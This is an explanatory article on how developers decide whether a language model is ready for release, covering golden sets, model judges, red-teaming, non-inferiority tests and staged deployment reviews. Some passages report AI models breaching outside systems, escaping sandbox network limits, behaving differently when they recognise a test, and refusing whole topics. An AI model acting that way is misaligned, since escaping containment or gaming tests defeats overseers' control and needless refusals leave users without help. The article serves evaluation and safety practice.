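# Deciding whether a language model is ready for release: golden sets, model judges and human red-teaming

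## What a release gate is and who decides

A release gate is one or more tests, with a rule set in advance for when the results block a language model's release. Developers often update language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, without changing their names. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of launching it. Each such update involves new training, and nobody can tell from the training method how the resulting model will behave, so developers have to test it. Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough.

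The rule separates a gate from testing in general. A developer that runs a hundred tests and releases the model based on an overall impression of the scores has evidence but no gate. A blocking test is one whose failure stops the release. The other measures are tracked, which means people monitor them but a bad value has no fixed consequence.

Developers test a release candidate, which is the exact model version proposed for release, together with its settings and safeguards. The settings are included because they change behaviour. For example, many models can now do more or less reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, where most usage happens, and its capability tests at maximum effort, to find the upper bound. A good safety score from those evaluations is evidence about the lowest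 settings, and a careful developer would want some check of the others too. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, also changes behaviour. When an update of GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt to soften the effects before it could withdraw the model. A prompt change can presumably make behaviour worse too, so changing the prompt after testing creates a new candidate.

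Developers usually compare the candidate with the deployed model, the version now in use. OpenAI notes in the system card for *GPT-5.6* (the safety report published with the model) that its comparison values come from recent snapshots of earlier models and may differ slightly from those it published before. It is safer, then, to run both models through the same tests than to copy the deployed model's old scores.

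### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Most gates start from a golden set, a curated collection of test items whose correct answers or verdicts people have checked and which the developer trusts as the reference. Each item is a prompt, conversation or task with criteria for passing. Because the items stay the same from one model to the next, a golden set is good at detecting regressions, which are things the old model did properly and the new one does not. It misses any failure for which nobody has written an item. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this use of fixed evaluations, which the company often builds after identifying a way in which a model fails and then uses to track that problem across model generations.

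Another weakness of a fixed test is that the model may recognise it, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI found that models that often "metagamed", or roughly, reasoned about the test as a test, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behave better when they know they are being watched. Still, the models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. If this holds generally (it is one developer's finding about one kind of behaviour), a golden set is more trustworthy for ranking a candidate against the deployed model than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

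A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers, but grading open conversation requires either people, who are slow and expensive, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. A model judge makes it practical to grade tens of thousands of answers, but its verdicts can be trusted only to the extent that they agree with human labels, which are trained people's verdicts on the same kind of output.

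In human red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the model fail and adapt their attempts to its answers, which isn't possible with a fixed list of items. One failure, documented with its transcript, model version and settings, is a finding and proves that the failure is possible. It provides little evidence of how common the failure is among ordinary users, since the testers went looking for it. If a red team finds no failures, that shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had. When programs or other models carry out the same kind of search, it is called automated red-teaming.

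The last kind of evidence comes from real users. In an A/B test, a small share of users receives the candidate while the rest keep the deployed model, and the developer compares ratings, preferences and patterns of use. This test comes closest to actual conditions. But users may give a thumbs-up to responses that are inaccurate or bad for them, and by this point members of the public are already using the candidate.

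### A pipeline in practice

OpenAI's account of May 2025 shows how one company put these pieces together. It began with offline evaluations: datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, which the company treated as a proxy for the model's value to users. Next came spot checks, informally "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spent significant time talking to each new model and judged whether it felt right. Then there were safety evaluations. For models at the frontier of capability, and for risky new product features, these included tests for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and red-teaming by people inside and outside the company. A small A/B test followed once a model had been through the safety checks and looked like an improvement. (OpenAI presented most of these as categories and not as strict steps;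 only the place of the A/B test is explicit.)

Some checks in this sequence had more power to stop a launch than others. OpenAI called its safety evaluations "blocking", and these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. It also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It used its measurements of hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception more to track progress than to block launches directly. The offline evaluations, the A/B test and the expert testers all informed the decision, but the testers had no veto. When some of them felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, the company launched it anyway. OpenAI afterwards committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where it has only proxy measurements or qualitative signals.

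That commitment fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a rule fixed beforehand, because an uneasy feeling has no threshold. However, a developer can decide in advance whose objection counts, what the objector must document, and who has to answer the objection before the launch proceeds. OpenAI's promise to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch goes partway toward this, as does its conclusion that no launch is small. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate safety documents for updates to existing models, including an addendum for a single update of GPT-6 Luna dated October 29, 2026.

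Google divides the work differently. Its guidance for developers, Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, last updated in November 2024, describes four types of evaluation:

- Development evaluations run throughout training and measure progress towards the launch criteria. The team building the model can use them to see whether a fix has worked.
- Assurance evaluations come at key milestones or at the end of training runs. A group outside the development team conducts them for governance and review, with strictly managed datasets, and passes only high-level insights back to those training the model.
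- Red-teaming sends specialist teams to attack the system in a less structured way, and its discoveries feed into both mitigations and better tests.
- External evaluations come from independent experts, who can design their own tests.

OpenAI's 2025 categories mostly sort evaluations by the question being tested (is the model useful, is it safe, do people like it), while Google's sort them by who runs the test and who may see the data. Google's distinction is important for a gate because a team that sees the blocking items every week will end up tuning the model to them, even in good faith, and the score will stop measuring what it was meant to measure. A development evaluation can therefore be excellent for building a model but a poor basis for deciding whether to release it.

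### The gate moves earlier

These descriptions treat the public launch as the decisive moment. That became harder to defend in 2026, at least for the most capable models, because serious problems arose before any launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks produced novel failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and only then restored limited access. In the same month, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

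OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out three stages. In research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, the model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The same model might therefore pass for work in a sandbox but fail for work on an employee's computer.

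The protections change from stage to stage. During training, when the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox, which is automated red-teaming of the sandbox rather than of the model's answers. In internal deployment, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. The report also describes an event of September 20, when a model in training exploited a flaw in network configuration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI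 halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, which shows that a stage can be interrupted after a model has been allowed to enter it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already distinguished "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before deployment, from "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes and requires safeguards during development too. The 2026 post makes review before deployment a normal step for frontier models rather than a special case. It also mentions a model that OpenAI held back, GPT-6.1 Astra, so the process has had at least one visible consequence.

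### Who reviews and who oversees

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out who is responsible for deployment decisions involving severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria.

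It is less clear how firmly this chain binds the company. The November 2026 post states only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which is weaker than a requirement. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The chain exists for severe harm, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been less robust and less formal than the one for tracked safety risks. Its account of the GPT-4o launch does not identify a body that made the decision.

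On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organisations would examine its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

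Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, immediately criticized the arrangement. She told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not already approved. Whatever their access, assessors who report on the quality of the tests have a different job from people who can stop a launch.

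In the European Union, some testing is a legal duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class the Act ties largely to the computation used in training, to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 text that helps providers show compliance, comes closer to a release gate. Its signatories decide in advance what level of systemic risk they accept, assess the model against it, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI has a separate document for models under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Neither the Act's testing duty nor the Code's safety commitments cover whether an assistant has become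 slightly worse at summarising letters, so the developer decides how to handle that.

### An example: models A and B

Suppose an invented company runs a public chat assistant that handles one million conversations a day. The assistant currently uses model A. The company has trained a successor, model B, and proposes to release it with a particular system prompt, a default level of reasoning and a filter that screens some requests. The release candidate is model B together with the prompt, reasoning level and filter. The company sets up four gates.

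| Gate | Condition for releasing B | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality | B falls short of A by no more than a small, previously fixed amount | Golden set of everyday tasks, graded largely by a model judge |
| Harmful requests | B's rate of violations stays under a fixed limit | Golden set of adversarial items, plus human red-teaming |
| Over-refusal | B declines harmless requests hardly more often than A | Harmless items that resemble harmful ones |
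| Failures that must not occur | Not one confirmed case | Dedicated items and human red-teaming, with people checking each suspected case |

The small amount in the first row is the non-inferiority margin, the largest drop against the deployed model that the release rule allows. The third gate limits over-refusal because a model that refused every request would meet the second gate's limit on violations but be useless. For the fourth gate, the company draws up a short list of behaviors, such as giving workable instructions for a biological weapon or encouraging suicide in a user who has mentioned it. The company also tracks the length of B's answers and the tone users prefer, but neither can stop the release.

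A gate can err in two ways. A false pass releases a model that should have been stopped, and a false block stops one that should have been released. Making the gate stricter reduces the first error at the price of more of the second, unless the tests themselves improve. How strict to be therefore depends on what each error costs. Suppose that after all the tests the company puts the probability that B is unacceptable at *p*. Releasing B has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false pass, while blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false block. Blocking is the better choice whenever

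*p* > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a false pass).

If the worry is an irritating tone, wrongly blocking B may be about as bad as wrongly passing it, and the company should block only if B is more likely than not to be unacceptable. If a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false block, as it might be for bad medical advice, a 5% chance that B is unacceptable is enough to block it. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is one in a thousand. These ratios are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely, but they show why applying the same strictness to all four gates would make little sense.

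Much of the difference comes from whether the harm can be undone. A company can withdraw a model with an irritating tone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in around 24 hours, but it cannot withdraw instructions that someone has already copied. OpenAI's criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely include that the harm be severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", so finding out after release would be too late. Scale also matters, because even a failure rate of one in 100,000 conversations would mean ten failures a day for B.

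False blocks are easier to overlook, because nobody sees what the blocked model would have done. They lose revenue, but they also keep users on A, which is harmful if B fixes a dangerous fault in A. Staff also learn to look for ways around a gate that regularly stops good models for bad reasons.

False passes often stem from assumptions made before anyone runs a test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what a developer must assume to infer safety from evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm. Their test tasks must be good proxies, so that a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous thing by some other route. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability, or they will underestimate it. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,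 think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people but see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own. They want regulation to halt development where the justification is inadequate. The list is useful even to people who don't support such regulation. For B, the company should write down beside each gate which failures the items cover, why success on them should carry over to real conversations, and how hard the testers tried.

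## Setting the pass rule: margins, sample sizes and error bars

The four gates for model B use phrases such as "a small, previously fixed amount" and "hardly more often than A". Before applying the gates, the company has to replace these phrases with numbers and decide how many items to test. It also has to allow for chance, since another set of items of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores.

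### Limits, comparisons and zero tolerance

An absolute limit is a fixed score that the candidate must meet, regardless of how the deployed model performs. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release system built on such limits. The system promotes a version that reaches the threshold on every measured dimension and rejects one that falls below a critical level on any of them (for example, 70% of the target). Engineers examine versions that narrowly miss a threshold.

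A bare threshold doesn't account for chance, however. Suppose the company allows violations on at most 2% of harmful requests, and B commits 15 violations on 1,000 adversarial items, or 1.5%. That is under the limit, but a model with a true rate (its rate over all requests of this kind) of 2.3% would do that well or better about one time in 20. If the company wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, it can accept no more than 12 violations.

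A no-regression rule compares the candidate with the deployed model and allows only a small drop in score. It suits ordinary quality because a model's pass rate depends on how hard the items are, so a score of 85% means little by itself. But the candidate can pass while keeping every fault the deployed model has.

Under a zero-tolerance rule, one confirmed failure stops the release. The rule means little unless it also states the number of attempts, because a team that makes only ten will rarely find a failure.

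### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The no-regression rule "B passes unless it is significantly worse than A" can let a worse model pass. In a significance test, the analyst assumes that the two models are equally good and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the difference usually counts as significant. A difference that isn't significant may mean that the models are equally good or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

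With only 100 items, and about as much disagreement between the models as in the example below, B would have to score roughly 6.5 points lower than A for the drop to be significant under the usual test. A model that was truly 5 points worse would pass about two-thirds of the time. The rule therefore gives the company an incentive to test on fewer items.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Call B's true pass rate minus A's *D*, and the non-inferiority margin *Δ*. The analyst starts from the hypothesis that B is unacceptably worse, *D* ≤ −*Δ*, and passes B only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. In practice this means that

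observed difference − 1.645 × standard error > −*Δ*.

The standard error measures how much the observed difference would typically vary from one sample of items to another. The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, roughly the worst value of *D* that remains plausible. Under this rule, a model that truly falls short by the whole margin or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing. Drug regulators have long used such tests. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, cites 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for the requirement to fix the margin before seeing the data.

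The faulty rule differs from this one only by a sign. It releases B if the observed difference *plus* 1.645 standard errors is above −*Δ*, so a noisier test makes release easier. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates that, with a true drop of 20 points, a margin of 5 and a standard error of 10, the faulty rule releases the model 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time. The paper also simulates a candidate tested on 32 categories, with 512 examples in each, whose drop slightly exceeds the margin in one category. A rule that blocks release only for statistically significant harm releases it in 99.7% of trials, against 2.6% for an exact non-inferiority test. Few users would notice such a small excess, but the 20-point example shows that the faulty rule also lets large losses through.

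### The comparison of A and B

The company runs both models on the same 1,000 everyday items. A passes 86% and B passes 85%.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| **A fails** | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Both models answered the same items, so the analyst can subtract A's result from B's on each one. The difference is −1 on 60 items, +1 on 50 and 0 on the other 890, so the average is −0.01, or −1 point. The variance of these differences is 0.11 − 0.01² = 0.1099, so the standard error of the average is √(0.1099 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05 points.

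An analyst who ignored the pairing would combine the separate standard errors of the two scores and get 1.57 points. Paired analysis is more precise because items that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, Miller (2024) called this a "free" reduction in variance. Much of current practice starts from this paper. When it came out, developers commonly put the highest score in bold without testing whether the difference could be noise.

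The lower bound for B is −1 − 1.645 × 1.05, or about −2.7 points. If the company has set a margin of 2 points, B does not pass. McNemar's test, an ordinary significance test that uses only the 110 items on which the models disagree, gives a *p*-value of about 0.39 on the same data, which is far from significant. The company would therefore have released B under the rule "B passes unless it is significantly worse".

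The best estimate of the drop is 1 point, which is within the margin, so this result does not show that B is unacceptable. But the test is too small to rule out a drop of more than 2 points. An analyst with no prior opinion about the difference would put the probability of such a drop at about 17%.

Some gates use this kind of probability directly. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a proposal for systems that answer from retrieved documents, bases its decision on the estimated probability of a regression large enough to matter in practice, by default 3 points. The gate blocks the release at a probability of 80% or higher, sends it for manual review at 50% to 80%, and promotes it below 50%. These defaults would let B through, since its probability of a 3-point drop is only about 3%. They are rather lenient, because they would release a model that has a 49% chance of being unacceptable. By the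 calculation in the previous section, that makes sense only if a false pass is hardly worse than a false block.

Sometimes a developer wants proof of improvement, for instance when changing models is expensive. *TestPrism* (2026) compares a revised strategy with the original on 100 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out both. Both strategies succeeded on 46 tasks, and both failed on 40. The revised strategy succeeded on 12 tasks that the original failed, and failed on two that the original completed. If each of these 14 changes were as likely to be a loss as a gain, 12 or more gains would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the revision passed. A hundred tasks were enough because the changes were so heavily in one direction.

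### Choosing the margin and the number of items

The margin should depend on what users can tolerate. If the items represent everyday use fairly well, a drop of 2 points means 20,000 more failed conversations a day among B's million. The company may accept that in exchange for a cheaper or faster model, and the trade-off is easier to judge in failed conversations than in points.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* also uses a margin of 2 points, partly because its paired comparisons could not establish a smaller one, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would do serious harm. In those cases, a developer would do better to set the margin according to the harm and then collect enough test items to support it. Otherwise, the amount of harm the developer accepts will depend on the size of the existing test set.

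For B, the lower bound has to rise from −2.7 to −2 points. If the pass rates and the amount of disagreement stayed the same, about 3,000 items would do it:

1.645 × √(0.1099 / *n*) = 0.01, so *n* ≈ 2,970.

But the rates would vary on new items. If B is truly 1 point worse than A, the observed drop on a 3,000-item test will be larger than 1 point about half the time, and B will then fail. A test's power is its chance of passing an acceptable model, and planners often aim for 80%. The table gives the approximate number of items needed for a 2-point margin when the models disagree on 11% of them.

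| B's true difference from A | Items for a 50% chance of passing | Items for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 330 | 760 |
| No difference | 740 | 1,700 |
| 1 point worse | 3,000 | 6,800 |
| 1.5 points worse | 11,900 | 27,000 |

Proving that a slightly worse model is still good enough therefore takes many questions. Miller's often-repeated advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an easier problem, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power and a two-sided 5% error rate. He assumed a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences, almost the same as in this example, and got 969 questions. He also assumed that each model's score on a question contains no random variation. With his own figures for right-or-wrong answers sampled once from each model, he would have needed nearly 3,900 questions.

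A developer can use fewer test items by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when the answer is clear. Checking after every hundred items and stopping at the first good result would make false passes much more common, so a sequential test needs a stopping rule that accounts for the repeated checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) tried such a rule on 100 randomly drawn pairs of models, testing whether one was at least 2 points better than the other. On average, the rule needed 63% as many examples as a fixed-size test.

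Official guidance now recommends this kind of planning, though in general terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide recommends using a power analysis to check the number of items, and balancing items, repeated trials and budget. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on how large a margin should be.

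### Related items and repeated answers

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but test writers often produce related ones, such as five questions about one document or one request in ten languages. A model that misreads the document may get all five questions wrong, so the five results carry less information than five unrelated ones.

Miller measured the effect on Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while a clustered one, which allows for correlation between scores on questions about the same passage, gave 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, but grew by only a tenth on another reading test. Because the size of the adjustment varies between tests, it has to be estimated from the data.

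Suppose B's 1,000 items were 200 situations, each worded in five ways, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.5 within each situation. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises from 1.05 to 1.82 points, and the lower bound falls to −4.0. The 1,000 results would then provide only about as much information as 333 independent items. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for clustered data like these. A cruder solution is to count each situation as one result, as in the improvement test in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes the release gate of a small self-training model.

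A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds noise to its score. Averaging several answers to each prompt removes some of that noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, using two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, and using four cut it by half. More answers could never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. An analyst who counted ten answers to each of 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent results would therefore understate the uncertainty, as with the reading passages.

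Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and can even increase the uncertainty. For a release decision, it also means the company would be testing a different candidate from the one it plans to release.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which the US standards institute NIST announced a February 2026 report, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same questions enough times can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly but still leave generalized accuracy uncertain. A release gate is normally meant to assess generalized accuracy, because users' prompts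 will differ from the 1,000 in the golden set.

The NIST report also tries generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy. But they rest on more assumptions, which a developer would have to check before using them to decide on a release.

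Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, which an average hides. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two models with the same accuracy may differ in this respect. Developers can target a fix at tasks that always fail, but unpredictable failures are harder to guard against. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want repeated runs to become a basic requirement.

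These error bars don't account for grading mistakes. If a model judge marks the answers, the company also has to correct for the judge's errors, as a later section explains.

### What zero failures can prove

For the fourth gate, suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts to get B to encourage suicide in a user who has mentioned it, and B never does. If its true failure rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

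(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. No failures in 300 attempts is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

If one in every thousand of B's conversations were like the attempts, a 1% rate would mean ten failures a day. A model that fails once in 1,000 such conversations would pass the 300-attempt test about 74% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 attempts without a failure. Zhang and colleagues apply the same caution to their own simulations, where no harmful releases in 4,000 trials still left an upper limit of 0.092%. (Their figure is a little higher than 3/4,000 because they use a two-sided interval.)

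The attempts also have to be independent and typical of what the company cares about. Three hundred answers to one prompt can bound the failure rate on that prompt, but they are very weak evidence about other prompts. For the same reason, the company can't use the formula to estimate the failure rate for ordinary users from a red-teaming exercise that found no failures.

### Many gates, many candidates, many releases

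Suppose the company runs 20 independent tests for harm, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model that is no worse than A. Such a model has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being flagged at least once.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each test a threshold of 0.25%. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it also makes real harm harder to detect. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the rule that tested for significant harm released the bad candidate in 92.7% of trials with one category, and in the 99.7% mentioned above with 32 categories and the correction.

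If each gate is a non-inferiority test and B must pass every one, the company does not need this correction to limit false passes. A model that is unacceptable on one gate gets through only if that gate's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other gates there are. But adding gates makes it more likely that a good model is blocked. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent gates, it passes them all only 12% of the time. To pass them all 90% of the time, it would need about a 99.5% chance on each.

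The company can let only a few tests block the release and track the others, combine several measures of the same quality into one score, or give the blocking tests more items. It can also plan a second test on fresh items to confirm an alarm. A second attempt is riskier with non-inferiority gates, because a bad model with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

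The same arithmetic applies when a developer saves many candidate versions of a model during training, tests them all and releases whichever passes. One will probably pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. Testing each at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, while dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. It is usually simpler to choose one candidate on separate development data and test only that one.

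Small losses can also add up over successive releases. GPT-4o had five updates in its first year or so. If each of five updates lowered a model's score by 1 point, well within a 2-point margin, the model would end up 5 points worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a limit on the total loss.

They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly synthetic and that they do not show developers can certify language-model updates with realistic numbers of items. When they tried the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits, every proposed update failed, including ones from a line of training that had improved average accuracy. The test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit and a 3-point margin. Their paper's general formula, which makes very few assumptions about the data, gives an uncertainty of about 41 points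 for 36 examples. No realistic update could have passed, as a power calculation would have shown beforehand.

### Writing the rule before seeing the results

Once the company knows that B's lower bound is −2.7 points, a 3-point margin, which B would pass, will start to look reasonable. Someone may also remove a few of the 60 items that only A passed because they are badly written, without checking the 50 that only B passed. Each change may be defensible, but if the company makes changes only when it dislikes the result, the 5% error rate no longer holds.

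The written rule should therefore specify the exact candidate, the items, the number of answers per item, the margin, the error rate and the method of calculation. It should also specify what happens after a failure and how the company will handle faulty items, preferably by having someone review them without knowing which model failed. Under *TestPrism*'s protocol, the old strategy stays in place if a challenger fails, and the developers may not use the results to keep searching with the same tasks. If B fails, the company therefore keeps A unless B, or a repaired version of it, passes on new items.

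Public guidance is similar. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, that begins with defining an evaluation's objective and ends with analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES likewise tells evaluators to specify what an evaluation is for before developing or running it. Both are voluntary, and a developer could follow both closely without committing to a threshold.

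In 2025, critics objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results from tests of dangerous capabilities and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but mostly did not explain how the results supported that conclusion or which results would have changed it. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI did not say what score would have put the model over its threshold. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but often did not explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on.

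One reply was that very high thresholds are defensible because the tests of the time did not require a model to remember and learn over long tasks, so good scores overstated its practical usefulness. This argument has some merit. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that finds errors that researchers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Finding those errors is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed.

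If a test does not closely match the real danger, the developer can set a high threshold or add a better test, and explain why in advance. If it wants to weigh several results together instead of relying on one number, it could still describe a few combinations that would lead it to withhold the model. Unless it states such conditions in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether a strong result would ever have stopped the release.

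## Building a golden set

The comparison of A and B assumed that the 1,000 items were marked correctly. Error bars account for chance in the choice of items, but not for a test that marks good answers wrong or omits the situations in which a model fails. In its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that people built.

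To build the set for B, the company states the behaviour it wants to measure and lists the situations the set must cover. It collects items for those situations, writes a labelling guide, and has at least two people label each item independently. Someone then settles the disagreements, and the company tests the finished set on models it already knows to be good or bad. Some practitioners would read real conversations before doing any of this.

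### Reading before writing

Hamel Husain, who teaches courses on testing AI products, is one of them. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying an Anthropic plugin that writes tests automatically. He and a colleague gave it conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin listed several possible failures and recommended a test of the rules for transferring a call. Neither of them had read the conversations yet, so they could not tell whether bad transfers happened or whether some other failure mattered more.

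Husain would start with error analysis, which means reading a sample of transcripts, noting what went wrong in each, and using the notes to decide which failures deserve a test. If the company reads 300 of A's conversations and finds invented facts in 24 but a rude tone in only two, it has a reason to write the items about invented facts first.

His evidence is a single session with one tool, and he credits the plugin with finding problems that other automated approaches had missed. Still, reading a few hundred transcripts takes little work compared with building a test for a failure that hardly ever occurs. Reading is less useful for finding rare disasters. Someone who reads 500 conversations has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. A reader also cannot find faults that only B has by reading A's transcripts.

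### Stating the behaviour

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality its builders want to know about. Refusal rates often lack it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the guide's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. This model would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would give a user in crisis neither support nor directions to human help. Anthropic regards declining to engage with such a user as a failure in itself.

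Anthropic had made a similar mistake years before. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a test of social bias with scores from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 because they were not answering the questions. Staff took the scores as progress until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

Both tests counted something that a useless model can also produce. A safer test describes what the user should receive. For B, "refuses questions about self-harm" might become "responds with care to a user who mentions suicidal thoughts, gives no information about methods, and points to human help". Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a checklist for a research grant programme, recommends giving each part its own pass or fail. Husain objected that the plugin's call-transfer test combined four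 failures, three of which a simple program could have checked. With separate marks, the company can see whether B's replies have become colder or more dangerous.

The company should also decide whether it wants to know how B behaves or why. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the guide separates observational tests of a model's behaviour from causal tests of whether an intervention changed that behaviour. Running A and B on the same items is an observational test. To learn whether the new filter made B safer, the company would have to run B with and without the filter.

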